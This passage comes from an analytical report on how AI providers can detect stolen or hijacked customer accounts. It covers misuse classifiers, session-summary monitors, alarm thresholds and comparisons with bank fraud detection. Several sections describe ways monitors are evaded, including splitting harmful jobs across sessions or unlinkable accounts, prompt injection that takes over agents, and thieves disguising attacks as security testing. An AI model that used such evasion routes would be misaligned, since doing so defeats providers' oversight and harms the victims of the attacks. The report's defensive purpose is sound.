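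The test data contained 300 fraudulent transactions by rings, groups of frauds that reuse one device across many cards. Tracking devices within one institution raised the number caught from 157 (52.3%) to 170 (56.7%), with almost no change in the false-positive rate. Bourla then divided the data among imaginary institutions and assumed that each fraud was confirmed after one day. Sharing between two institutions caught another 1.4% of ring fraud beyond what an institution's own history could catch, and sharing among ten caught another 2.7%.

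Those gains are small mainly because confirmation came too late. About 78% of the ring transactions happened before any institution had confirmed fraud by that ring, and with a seven-day delay the share rose to 89%. With ten institutions, only 39 ring transactions came after another institution had confirmed the ring. Institutions working alone caught 19 of these, and sharing raised that to 28. When the rings changed devices, the gain from sharing disappeared.

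AI providers face the same problem with speed. Jet Night made its half million calls in under eight hours, so a warning the next day would have come too late for that key, though it might have protected others in the pool. Providers could save time by sharing unconfirmed suspicions, but one provider's false alarm could then spread to the others, and a cloud exit wrongly listed as a proxy could cause trouble for thousands of customers.

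In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, approved three standards that let companies warn each other quickly about security problems (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The Shared Signals Framework carries the messages, CAEP covers changes to a login session, and RISC covers changes to an account's security. Before then, a service that relied on another company's login system had no standard way to learn that something had gone wrong after the user logged in.

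RISC includes a "credential compromise" message, which must identify the account and the type of credential and can include the time of discovery (OpenID Foundation, 2025). CAEP, which the OpenID Foundation intends for "human or robotic users", has a "session revoked" message. If an employer's security software finds an infostealer on a laptop, the company's login system could signal an AI provider to end the employee's session there.

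This would help most with chat accounts that people open through their employer's login system. API keys are harder to cover because the AI provider issues them, and outside login companies may not know they exist. A warning from one AI provider to another also has to identify the customer in a way both recognize. An email address might work for a subscriber, but a large company may have dozens of organizations at each provider under different names.

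In its announcement, the OpenID Foundation says that Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted the standards, but it doesn't name any AI developer. The Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* reports that eight products successfully used the final versions of the framework and CAEP in a 2025 test. The working group decided in September 2026 to revise a further document, on making CAEP products work together, and start its review again, according to the Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

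AI companies exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an arrangement, limited to member companies, for sharing information about weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities and threats. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, threats include attempts to gain unauthorized access to models, and members may share likely attackers, methods of attack and technical indicators. A list of a resale proxy's addresses seems to qualify. The Forum says members have shared information in all three categories, but its update doesn't mention hijacked customer accounts. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies that aren't members.

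AI developers have been cooperating more closely, mostly to counter model copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced in April 2026 that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Sharing this information should also help the owners of stolen keys, since copying campaigns and resellers of stolen access often use the same proxies. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

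The Frontier Model Forum warns that uncertainty over what companies may legally share can limit such exchanges. A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by warning the victim, as happened with Comet. A customer who learns that one AI key has leaked can also revoke other providers' keys stored in the same place.

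## Comparing the work requested with the customer's usual work

An AI provider receives the task with every request, so it can check whether the work is harmful and whether it is the kind of work the customer normally does. A bank, by contrast, can see the amount and destination of a payment but often has to guess what the money is for.

Suppose a company that makes payroll software uses its AI service key to answer employees' questions about their payslips. One night, someone uses that key to run an agent that scans networks in three foreign countries for outdated login pages. On the same night, a security-testing firm runs an almost identical scan for a client that hired it to look for weaknesses. A provider that reads only the commands can't tell which scan is a crime. Knowing that one of the customers makes payroll software helps a great deal, because such a company has little reason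 to scan foreign networks.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) treats writing a security patch as always harmless and deploying a worm or stealing credentials as always harmful. It treats scanning a network or testing its defences as harmful only if the purpose is malicious. A customer's past work is most useful for judging tasks like scanning, since a provider can object to a worm without knowing anything about the customer.

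The comparison can also catch intruders whose work is harmless. Someone who uses the payroll company's key to write a phone app would pass every check for harm, but that work has no obvious connection to a payroll help program. If harmful work matches the customer's usual work, the customer may well be responsible, rather than someone with a stolen key.

### Classifiers that read one exchange

A misuse classifier scores a request or an answer for harm. Many classifiers are themselves language models, so running one on every step of a long agent session is slow and expensive. Alfano's team, at the AI company Reflection AI, built a much smaller one. It reads the activations, which are internal numbers that an AI model computes for each token it processes, and updates its score after every token. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, running the classifier on an extra chip reduced the model's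 output by only 0.6%.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set. They then tested it on new agent sessions, split into short parts such as a single request or action. It caught 93.1% of the harmful parts and wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7% of the harmful parts. Language models had labeled which parts were harmful, so some of the apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

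The false alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The small classifier flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity. The real gap is probably wider, because a coding session is much longer than a question and gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. At that rate, an employee of the security-testing firm who asked 50 such cybersecurity questions a day would set off about three false alarms. However, the questions came from a test of whether models refuse legitimate requests, so they may sound more suspicious than a tester's average question.

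Kimi K3 and two other language models wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of the same questions. They caught 75% to 77% of a matching set of harmful requests, compared with 79% for the small classifier. A provider could therefore run the small classifier on all its traffic and use one of the slower language models only when a customer does security work.

Harm flags also seem to be common compared with hijacked accounts. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 can pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Some of those requests are dangerous, so this isn't a false-positive rate. But if the true figure is near 5%, and only about 1 account in 1,000 is hijacked, nearly all the flagged sessions must come from the accounts' owners.

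To find stolen accounts, the provider can track how many flags each customer usually gets as part of that customer's baseline. Three flags tonight are normal for the security-testing firm if it gets three every night. If the payroll company had only two in the past year and gets three tonight, the account's use has changed, even if each flag is weak evidence of harm.

### Summaries of whole sessions

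Some misuse is visible only when many harmless-looking steps are viewed together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic monitors computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or defrauding advertisers with fake clicks, and a reviewer can't tell which from one click. In hierarchical summarization, a model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so that a reviewer can see the overall pattern. Thousands of clicks on advertisements across unrelated websites would look much more like fraud than testing. Sumers and colleagues present this as early research with room to improve.

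A summary of one step taken with the payroll company's key might read "checks which software version a server is running", which administrators do every day. A summary of the whole night might read "looks for outdated login pages at 400 organizations in three countries and ranks them by how easy they would be to enter". The second summary is far more useful to a reviewer, and much shorter than the session.

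*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much the extra context helps, using conversations in which a user splits a harmful job into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. Each was allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. A single AI model wrote the agent's side of every conversation and made up the tool results, so real sessions may be harder to monitor.

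The monitor that read everything raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the job in only 17% of the harmful conversations, compared with about 50% for the best monitor in the study. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, often because the agent was doing preparatory work that caused no direct harm. Pramod's team counts early alarms as failures because they interrupt the agent too soon. They should matter much less to a provider looking for an intruder, since it wants to know before any harm happens, though preparatory work gives a reviewer little evidence.

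In the study, when the agent refused as soon as the job turned harmful, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most of the AI models tested. The researchers count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. But a request for help with an attack can be evidence of account takeover even if the model refuses it, so a provider looking for hijacked accounts should keep a record of refused requests.

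Intruders can also take control of an agent through prompt injection, without stealing its key. Against these attacks, a monitor that evaluated the conversation's content had an AUC of 52%, barely better than guessing. A monitor that had the same context but evaluated only the agent's actions had an AUC of 98.5%. This difference is a good reason to summarize what the agent did as well as what the user requested.

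An intruder can also split a job across separate sessions, which a monitor that checks one conversation at a time won't connect. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* tested a monitor that looks for harmful clusters among many independent requests, and found that split-up tasks could still often evade it. Using several accounts is even harder to counter. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against jobs split across accounts that the provider can't link, and every one either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. If shared addresses or timing do link the accounts, the provider can at least summarize their work together.

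### Comparing tasks with the organization's past

The provider can make part of this comparison without understanding the task. Most programs begin each request with the same instructions from their developer. The payroll company's instructions might explain how to read a payslip and forbid advice about tax avoidance. An intruder who calls the model from their own software has no reason to include that text. The provider can store a hash of the usual instructions and notice when requests arrive without them. Developers often edit their instructions, so a new version proves little. Entirely different instructions arriving while the old version is still in use would be a stronger warning.

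The provider can check the tools in each request in the same way, as in the earlier example where requests made with the accounting firm's key suddenly included a command-line tool. This check is much weaker if the payroll company's developers also use its key for a coding agent, because coding agents normally have a command line.

To compare the tasks themselves, a provider can use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the provider can measure how far a new request is from older ones. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the distance from clusters of past harmless requests. It also proposes flagging a request that a classifier confidently rates as harmless but whose embedding is close to those of dangerous requests. The paper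 doesn't test this monitoring, so it gives no error rates.

A provider looking for account takeover could measure how far a request is from the organization's own past requests instead of everyone's. The foreign scan would then be far from the payroll company's payslip questions but close to many of the security-testing firm's old jobs. But distance alone doesn't explain why a request is unusual. If the payroll company started translating its help pages into Polish, those requests could also be far from its past ones. A language model given summaries of the old and new work should be able to explain the translations more easily than the scan.

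The error rates from Alfano's and Pramod's teams don't apply to this comparison, because they measure how well a monitor recognizes harm. To judge unusual work, the provider has to know how often honest customers start something new. If 1% do so on a given day and 0.1% of accounts are hijacked, even a perfect detector of new work would flag about ten honest customers for each hijacked account. Very few of those customers would be starting to scan foreign networks, so it makes sense to look first at work that is both new and possibly harmful.

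The comparison is least useful when the customer's normal work includes almost everything. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot may send poems, legal questions and computer code through one key on the same afternoon. Here the provider has to rely on the fixed instructions, the network and the other signals that don't depend on the topic.

### What each method concludes about the two scans

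The table shows how the methods apply to the payroll company, assuming a thief has its key, and to the security-testing firm, assuming its scan is genuine.

| Method | Payroll company | Security-testing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on single exchanges | A few flags, more than in the whole past year | A few flags, as on most nights |
| Summary of the session | A systematic search for weak login pages abroad | The same, perhaps with a report for the client at the end |
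| Instructions and tools | The payslip instructions are missing and a command line has appeared | The firm's usual instructions and tools |
| Distance from past tasks | Far from everything in the history | Close to dozens of earlier jobs |
| Overall | Probably theft | No sign of theft |

The likelihood ratio used in the login examples can also measure how much the customer's history adds. Suppose an intruder is using 1 key in 10,000, and 10% of intruders scan networks on a given day. If payroll companies run such scans themselves on only 1 day in 10,000, a scan is 1,000 times as likely with an intruder as without one. Seeing a scan then raises the probability of an intruder from 0.01% to about 9%. If the requests also come from a new network, which had a ratio of 18 in the earlier example, the probability rises to about 64%.

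These numbers are invented, and the provider can't get the last one from a single company's records. A year without a scan is consistent with a rate of 1 day in 500 as well as 1 in 10,000, so the provider has to estimate the rate from many similar companies. The two signals also may not be independent, because a payroll company that begins testing its own defences might well run the tests from a new machine. It would then be scanning its own servers, so the provider should check who owns the scanned addresses before treating the scan as evidence that the account was stolen.

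The same calculation would treat a scan from the security-testing firm's account as evidence that nobody had stolen its key. If the firm runs scans on 80% of days and intruders do so on only 10%, a scan is eight times as likely without an intruder as with one. Relying on that evidence would be a serious mistake if thieves choose security firms' keys to disguise their attacks, because they might then scan as often as the firm does, and a scan would be no evidence either way.

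When the customer is a security testing firm, an unfamiliar target is weak evidence of a hijacked account, because the firm has new clients all the time. The provider may learn more from what the user does after finding a weakness. A tester usually documents it and moves on, whereas a thief may copy the target's customer database. Copying isn't conclusive, though, because some contracts allow testers to copy a sample of data as proof. If a thief stops after the scan, the provider has no later activity to compare.

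### Customers with vetted access

AI companies give some customers models or permissions that the public can't have. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as available only to approved partners. OpenAI, through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, lets approved businesses and security professionals use its models for security work that could also help an attacker.

A stolen credential with this kind of access should be worth more than an ordinary one, because a buyer can't get the same access by opening a fake account. Vetted customers also do the kind of work that classifiers most often mistake for an attack. So the accounts intruders have the most reason to want are among the hardest to monitor by content.

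Anthropic reports that groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Others have gained ordinary access through a supplier, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. In the misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026, the intruders used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation. That's mildly reassuring, though the published cases aren't a complete record.

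The contracts for these programs narrow what counts as normal use. Under the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, OpenAI approves an organization ID along with specific API keys and user IDs. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and may not share or sell that access without written consent. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorized use. It is responsible for everything that happens under the approved credentials, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply.

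These terms make some intrusions easier to recognize. If a user who isn't on the approved list gets access, OpenAI can treat that as a breach without judging the task. A key used in a resale proxy should also stand out, because the customer isn't supposed to pass on requests from outsiders. The list doesn't help detect a thief who copies an approved key and uses it for something that looks like security testing.

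The addendum allows authorized security testing, malware analysis and the planning of simulated attacks, but not attacks on live systems without permission. The provider usually can't verify that permission from the traffic, since anyone can type that a client has agreed. A record of legitimate payments isn't proof either. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted.

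The government version of OpenAI's program has stricter rules for contractors, who may use it only to support the approved government work. They may not use it for general corporate security, resale or customer-facing products. A contractor may also have private clients who need similar tests, so an employee who uses the wrong account for their work could look like an intruder.

Stronger logins may protect vetted accounts more than better classifiers would. Clauday's *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys. The Trusted Access Tier Just Got Operational*, a post on an unofficial site, reports that OpenAI required program members to use a passkey or hardware security key by June 1. If so, a stolen password is no longer enough to log in, but copied API keys and session tokens would still work unless they were bound to a device or network.

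### When the provider can't keep or read the work

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. It leaves this content out for customers it approves for Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. A classifier can therefore still flag tonight's scan as possibly harmful, but the provider has no stored conversations to summarize or compare with the scan. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer subscriptions, so they don't have this gap.

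Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen business credentials as one reason, since they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. The rule covers all Fable and Mythos models, including those used through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though some customers are temporarily exempt. Older Claude models follow the customer's existing retention settings. If a customer has zero retention on those models, an intruder can use them without leaving stored conversations, and the published cases suggest that intruders find the older models useful enough for their purposes.

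Thirty days is also a short history, so a company that tests its own defences once a year would appear to be doing something new every time. If an intruder stays for a month, as the hacktivist GTG-50029 did, their work will be mixed into all of the stored history. The provider could avoid both problems by keeping a brief description of each customer's usual tasks for longer than it keeps the conversations, if its contract allows.

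Both companies are now introducing systems that keep the history where the customer controls it. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. That may be enough for this comparison, because OpenAI knows what kind of business the customer runs, and a "cyber" alert is a much stronger sign of misuse at a payroll company than at a security-testing firm.

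Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, examines a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It sends alerts to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. The staff can find out whether anyone scheduled a scan that night, while the provider can only guess from the traffic. But this only works if someone there reads the alerts. It could also fail if the intruder has taken over the cloud account that holds the history and can delete it.

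Encryption can limit access further. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses running safety checks with confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to hide data from the people who operate the machine. The checks can still run automatically, but Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. If the security-testing firm appeals against a false alarm, OpenAI's staff may have to decide without seeing the work unless the firm shows it to them, and the firm may have promised its clients not to.

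## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring the errors

A detector scores each account, and the provider sets the threshold score at which it will act. A lower threshold catches more intruders but disturbs more honest customers.

### Precision at a low base rate

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N organizations, b·N are hijacked, and the detector flags r·b·N of them. It also flags f·(1 − b)·N honest ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

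```
precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))
```

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 organizations, of which 100 are hijacked, and its detector has 80% recall. These numbers are invented, like all the examples with a million organizations below.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

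Recall is 80% in every row of the table, which would require a better detector for each row. Raising the threshold alone reduces false alarms but also lowers recall.

Improving recall hardly helps precision. Even a detector that caught all 100 hijacked organizations would have a precision of only 1% if its false-positive rate were 1%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

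The provider also doesn't know the base rate. The detector in the first row would have a precision of 7.4% if 1,000 organizations were hijacked instead of 100, and 0.08% if only 10 were. So a provider can't guarantee a detector's precision, even if it knows the recall and false-positive rate exactly.

It's also easy to mix up time periods. If the provider scores every organization daily, a false-positive rate of 0.01% means about 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If the 100 takeovers occur over a whole year, precision for the year is about 0.2%, not 44%. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the provider says whether it applies to a request, a day or a year.

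### Adding a second check

A provider can get much better precision by running a second check on the organizations that the first one flags. If the second check has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it keeps 72 of the 80 hijacked organizations that the first check flagged and about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones. Precision rises from 0.8% to 42%, but the provider misses eight takeovers that the first check had caught.

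The second check only has to examine about 10,000 organizations instead of a million, so it can be slow and expensive. For example, a language model could read summaries of each account's recent work.

But this calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the first check flags new networks and the second flags new client software, a customer who moves a program to a cloud server will probably set off both. If the second check wrongly flags 1% of honest customers overall but 20% of those the first check flagged, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 3.5%.

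The two checks' results are also correlated for intruders, which helps. The first check has already missed many of the quiet intruders, so those it caught may be easier than average for the second check to catch. The gain is small because the second check can flag at most the 80 hijacked organizations that the first check passes to it.

The provider should therefore measure the second check's error rate on accounts that the first check flagged, not on customers in general. It should also choose a second check that fails for different reasons than the first. For example, whether a key appears in a stolen-credential dump has little to do with whether the customer has just moved to a new server.

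### Choosing a threshold from costs

As the threshold moves, recall and the false-positive rate rise and fall together. Plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve, and each point on it corresponds to a possible threshold. *An Evaluation of the Minimum Expected Cost Metric for Intrusion Detection Systems* describes choosing the point with the lowest expected cost.

To set the threshold, the provider needs to estimate the harm from a missed takeover, the cost of suspending an honest business by mistake, and the cost of an analyst's time on each suspension. The harm from a missed takeover is the harm per day multiplied by the number of days until something else stops the intruder. Suppose that is $4,000 a day for five days, or $20,000. Suppose also that a mistaken suspension costs $2,000 on average, and that an analyst spends half an hour on each suspension at $80 an hour, or $40. The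 example ignores the cost of interrupting a hijacked customer's own work.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hijacked, suspended | Honest, suspended | Harm from misses | Wrongful suspensions and analysts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | $200,000 | $20.4 million | $20.6 million |
| Low | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | $400,000 | $2.04 million | $2.44 million |
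| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | $800,000 | $206,000 | $1.01 million |
| Highest | 30% | 0.001% | 30 | 10 | $1.4 million | $22,000 | $1.42 million |

The high threshold causes the least total harm, even though it misses 40 of the 100 takeovers. Lowering it one step would catch 20 more but suspend 900 more honest customers.

The same costs give a rule for a single account. Suspension is worthwhile if the probability of an intruder multiplied by $20,000 exceeds the probability of an honest customer multiplied by $2,000, plus $40 for the analyst. This is true when the probability of an intruder is above about 9%, so the provider should sometimes suspend accounts that are probably innocent. But if the customer is a hospital and a wrongful suspension would cost $200,000, the provider should wait until it is about 91% sure there is an intruder.

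The harm is the hardest of the three to estimate because it can't be reliably judged from an intruder's spending. A provider that measures harm only in dollars will set its threshold too high for intruders like the hacktivist who copied 140,000 people's records. For accounts with vetted access to restricted models, the provider could assume greater harm and therefore use a lower threshold.

### Different thresholds for different responses

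Suppose the provider can also email the owner to ask about the activity. A needless email costs $5 in annoyance and support, and an email about a real takeover prevents the harm half the time. Emailing is then worthwhile if the probability of an intruder is above about 0.05%, compared with the 9% needed to justify suspension.

Combining suspension with email costs less than using either alone. If the provider suspends accounts above the high threshold and emails the owners of those between the lowest threshold and the high one, the total cost is about $760,000. Suspension alone costs $1.01 million at best, and email alone about $1.15 million. A provider that uses a single threshold for both responses will either suspend too many customers or email too few.

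Walusimbi and Ssentongo's bank design has separate thresholds of this kind. Their system logs events with a risk score below 0.30 and takes no other action. It asks for extra proof of identity from 0.30, blocks the session from 0.60, and freezes the account and alerts an analyst immediately from 0.85. In their test, about 4% of events reached the top level. That was reasonable because about 4% of the simulated events were attacks, but a real bank that froze accounts after 4% of events would lock out many legitimate customers.

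A provider also has a limited number of analysts. At the lowest threshold in the table, reviewing about 10,000 suspensions would take 5,000 hours, or a day's work for roughly 630 people. At the high threshold, ten people could do the reviews in a day. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes this problem at a retail bank. If the bank raises more alerts than it can process, it drops some of them and customers get too many messages, but if it raises too few, it misses fraud that it had the staff to investigate. The study's solution is software that adjusts the threshold as conditions change.

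Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. For an AI provider, waiting is reasonable if the account's use is only slightly odd. It would have been a bad choice with the resale proxy Jet Night, which made half a million calls in under eight hours.

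### What banks achieve

Banks deal with base rates similar to the one in the invented example. According to *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026), about 1 in 2,500 British payments in 2025 was fraudulent. The rate was about 1 in 6,000 for payments started through open banking, which lets other companies' apps send money from a customer's bank account.

In most of the open banking fraud, scammers tricked victims into sending the money themselves. Fraud by someone who had broken into the account, which is closer to account takeover, made up 0.007% of open banking payments in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1 in 14,000.

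The fraud rate in that quarter was 0.024% for consumers and 0.003% for businesses. If an AI provider's base rates differ as much, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate for both groups would produce about eight times as many false alarms per hijacked account among business customers as among consumers. It would make sense to calculate precision separately for chat subscribers and API customers.

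Comparing banks' error rates is difficult because companies use the same words for different things. *Mixed Quantum-Classical Method For Fraud Detection with Quantum Feature Selection* (2022) gives two common measures. The hit rate is the share of fraudulent money that the bank stopped, or recall measured by value. The false alarm ratio is the number of false alerts for each true one. The fraud software company Feedzai calls this ratio the "false positive rate" in *What Best-in-Class Fraud Prevention Looks Like* (2026). The consultancy Sopra Steria, in *False positives are a cost centre*, uses the same name for the share of alerts that are false. None of these measures is the share of legitimate payments flagged by mistake.

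Feedzai compared banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa as if each intervened in 0.1% of transactions. The best stopped over 70% of fraud by value, with 12 to 14 false alarms for each real fraud. Banks in a weaker group stopped 40% to 60% and sometimes had more than 30 false alarms per fraud. Sopra Steria says it isn't unusual for 95% of a bank's alerts to be false, or 19 false alerts for each real threat. It adds that there is no clear industry-wide data on what a good rate would be.

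A ratio of 13 false alarms to 1 correct one corresponds to a very low false-positive rate. If a bank flags 0.1% of payments and 13 out of 14 flags are wrong, it is flagging about 0.09% of legitimate payments, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. An AI provider with that false-positive rate and 70% recall would catch 70 of the 100 hijacked organizations in the invented example and flag about 930 honest ones. The ratio is again about 13 to 1, so a provider that matched the best banks would still have a precision of 7%.

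Feedzai sells fraud detection, so it benefits from a ranking that makes most banks look in need of improvement. It also claims that false alarms can cost nearly three times as much as the fraud itself, through lost sales and departing customers. The size of that effect is uncertain, but other evidence suggests that false alarms are a common complaint. *Fraud in the Age of AI* reports a survey by FICO, another fraud software company, in which 33% of organizations overall and 50% in the Asia-Pacific region described their false-positive rates as high or very high.

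*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) tested a new model on card payments at the Spanish bank BBVA. With recall fixed at 89%, precision rose from about 12% to 41%, so false alarms fell from nearly eight per fraud to about one and a half. But the new model didn't at first reduce the total cost in euros, because it missed about as many frauds as the bank's existing system, which was better at catching the expensive ones. The researchers had to adjust the threshold.

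National fraud figures also depend on whether they count cases or money. The banking trade body UK Finance (2026) reports that British remote banking fraud, which includes break-ins to online and mobile accounts, rose 11% to 37,646 cases in 2025, while losses fell 27% to £104.4 million. Neopay, a consultancy for payment companies, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of losses across all unauthorized fraud, or about 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal. An AI provider that measured recall by value in this way would score well if it stopped resellers, even if it missed every quiet attack.

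### Fraud ceilings in EU payment rules

Banks in the European Union must normally ask for two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code on a phone, before an online payment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip this step for a payment its monitoring judges low-risk, but only if the bank's fraud rate stays below a ceiling. The rules have applied since September 14, 2019.

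| Largest payment exempted | Maximum fraud rate, online card payments | Maximum fraud rate, online transfers |
|---|---:|---:|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The bank calculates the rate by dividing the value of fraudulent online payments by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days. It must count fraud even if it later recovers the money. If the rate exceeds the ceiling for two consecutive quarters, the bank loses the exemption for that range of payments until the rate has been at or below the ceiling for a quarter. An auditor must check the method, the model and the reported rates at least once a year.

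These ceilings limit how much fraud gets through, but not how many honest customers a bank disturbs. A bank could meet them by challenging every payment, but it would then get no benefit from the exemption. This gives banks a reason to improve detection instead of just adding checks.

The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking regulator and central bank, puts card fraud in 2024 at 0.033% of the value of payments and transfer fraud at 0.001%. Banks used the low-risk exemption for about 29% of the online card payments they accepted without the extra proof. Fraud rates on these payments ranged from 0.01% to 0.17%, depending on the reason for skipping the proof.

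Among bank transfers, fraud was more common when the bank had asked for the extra proof than when it hadn't. The regulators explain that banks mostly ask for it on large or risky transfers, which already attract more fraud. An AI provider that challenges only suspicious sessions may likewise find more takeovers among them, and it shouldn't conclude from this that the challenges don't work.

The EU is replacing these rules. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected publication of the new regulation in the second half of 2026 and compliance from the first half of 2028. New technical standards on monitoring, fraud statistics and exemptions would follow about a year after the regulation enters into force.

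An AI provider could adopt a similar rule, skipping extra checks on low-risk activity only while its measured losses from account takeover stay below a set limit. The rule works for banks because their customers usually notice missing money, but a provider that learns of only a small share of its account takeovers could stay below almost any limit.

### Measuring recall when victims don't report

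To calculate recall, a provider needs labels, which record the accounts that intruders hijacked. Labels drawn only from the obvious sources, confirmed alarms and complaints, can make a poor detector look excellent.

Suppose intruders hijack 100 accounts and the detector catches 40. Only 10% of the other 60 owners notice and complain, which is the share of missed fraud that the study of adaptive bank thresholds assumed customers would report. The provider then knows about 46 takeovers, including the 40 it caught, so it calculates a recall of 87% when the true figure is 40%.

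Payment companies have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month test of Daredevil, software that asks users of a mobile app to verify their payment method. The app challenged 12,474 suspicious payments. Daredevil passed 7,612 of them, and 12 of those led to chargebacks, in which the bank reverses a disputed payment. The study reports this as a false-negative rate of 0.16%.

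But 0.16% is the share of approved payments that turned out to be fraudulent, not the share of fraud that Daredevil missed. The researchers had no data from the app on how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were legitimate. If 100 of them were fraudulent, Daredevil missed about 11% of the fraud, and if 4,000 were, it missed 0.3%. The researchers also acknowledge that some victims may never have reported a fraudulent charge.

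The definition of a case matters too. If a provider counted only takeovers that cost the owner money, it would leave out an intruder who stayed within the owner's monthly subscription, even one who used the account to attack a hospital.

### Labels that arrive late

Suppose a provider tests its detector on March's activity and checks the results on April 1. An owner who will only discover a theft when reading the bill in mid-April hasn't complained yet. If the detector also missed the theft, it goes uncounted and recall looks too high. The provider may also count a correct alarm as false because the owner hasn't answered it yet, which makes precision look too low.

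The provider can wait, perhaps 90 days, before calculating the results, and recalculate them later. The EBA and ECB regularly revise their fraud data and warn against comparing figures from different editions of their report. An AI provider that compares this month's incomplete results with last year's complete ones could mistake a delay in complaints for an improvement.

The test data should also come from a later period than the data used to build the detector, as in Capital One's test of its ATLAS system. If a provider splits a year of sessions at random, sessions from the same resale proxy will end up in both the training and test data. The detector can then do well by recognizing that proxy's addresses, which won't help it catch a new proxy. Walusimbi and Ssentongo split their simulated data so that each part had the same share of attacks, and they don't mention separating earlier events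 from later ones.

Attacks also made up 1.45% of sessions and 5.25% of transactions in their data, far more than a provider would see. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 54% if 1.45% of sessions are attacks, but only 0.8% if 0.01% are. Researchers often need the extra attacks to have enough examples, but the provider should then recalculate precision with a realistic base rate.

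### Staging takeovers and auditing accounts

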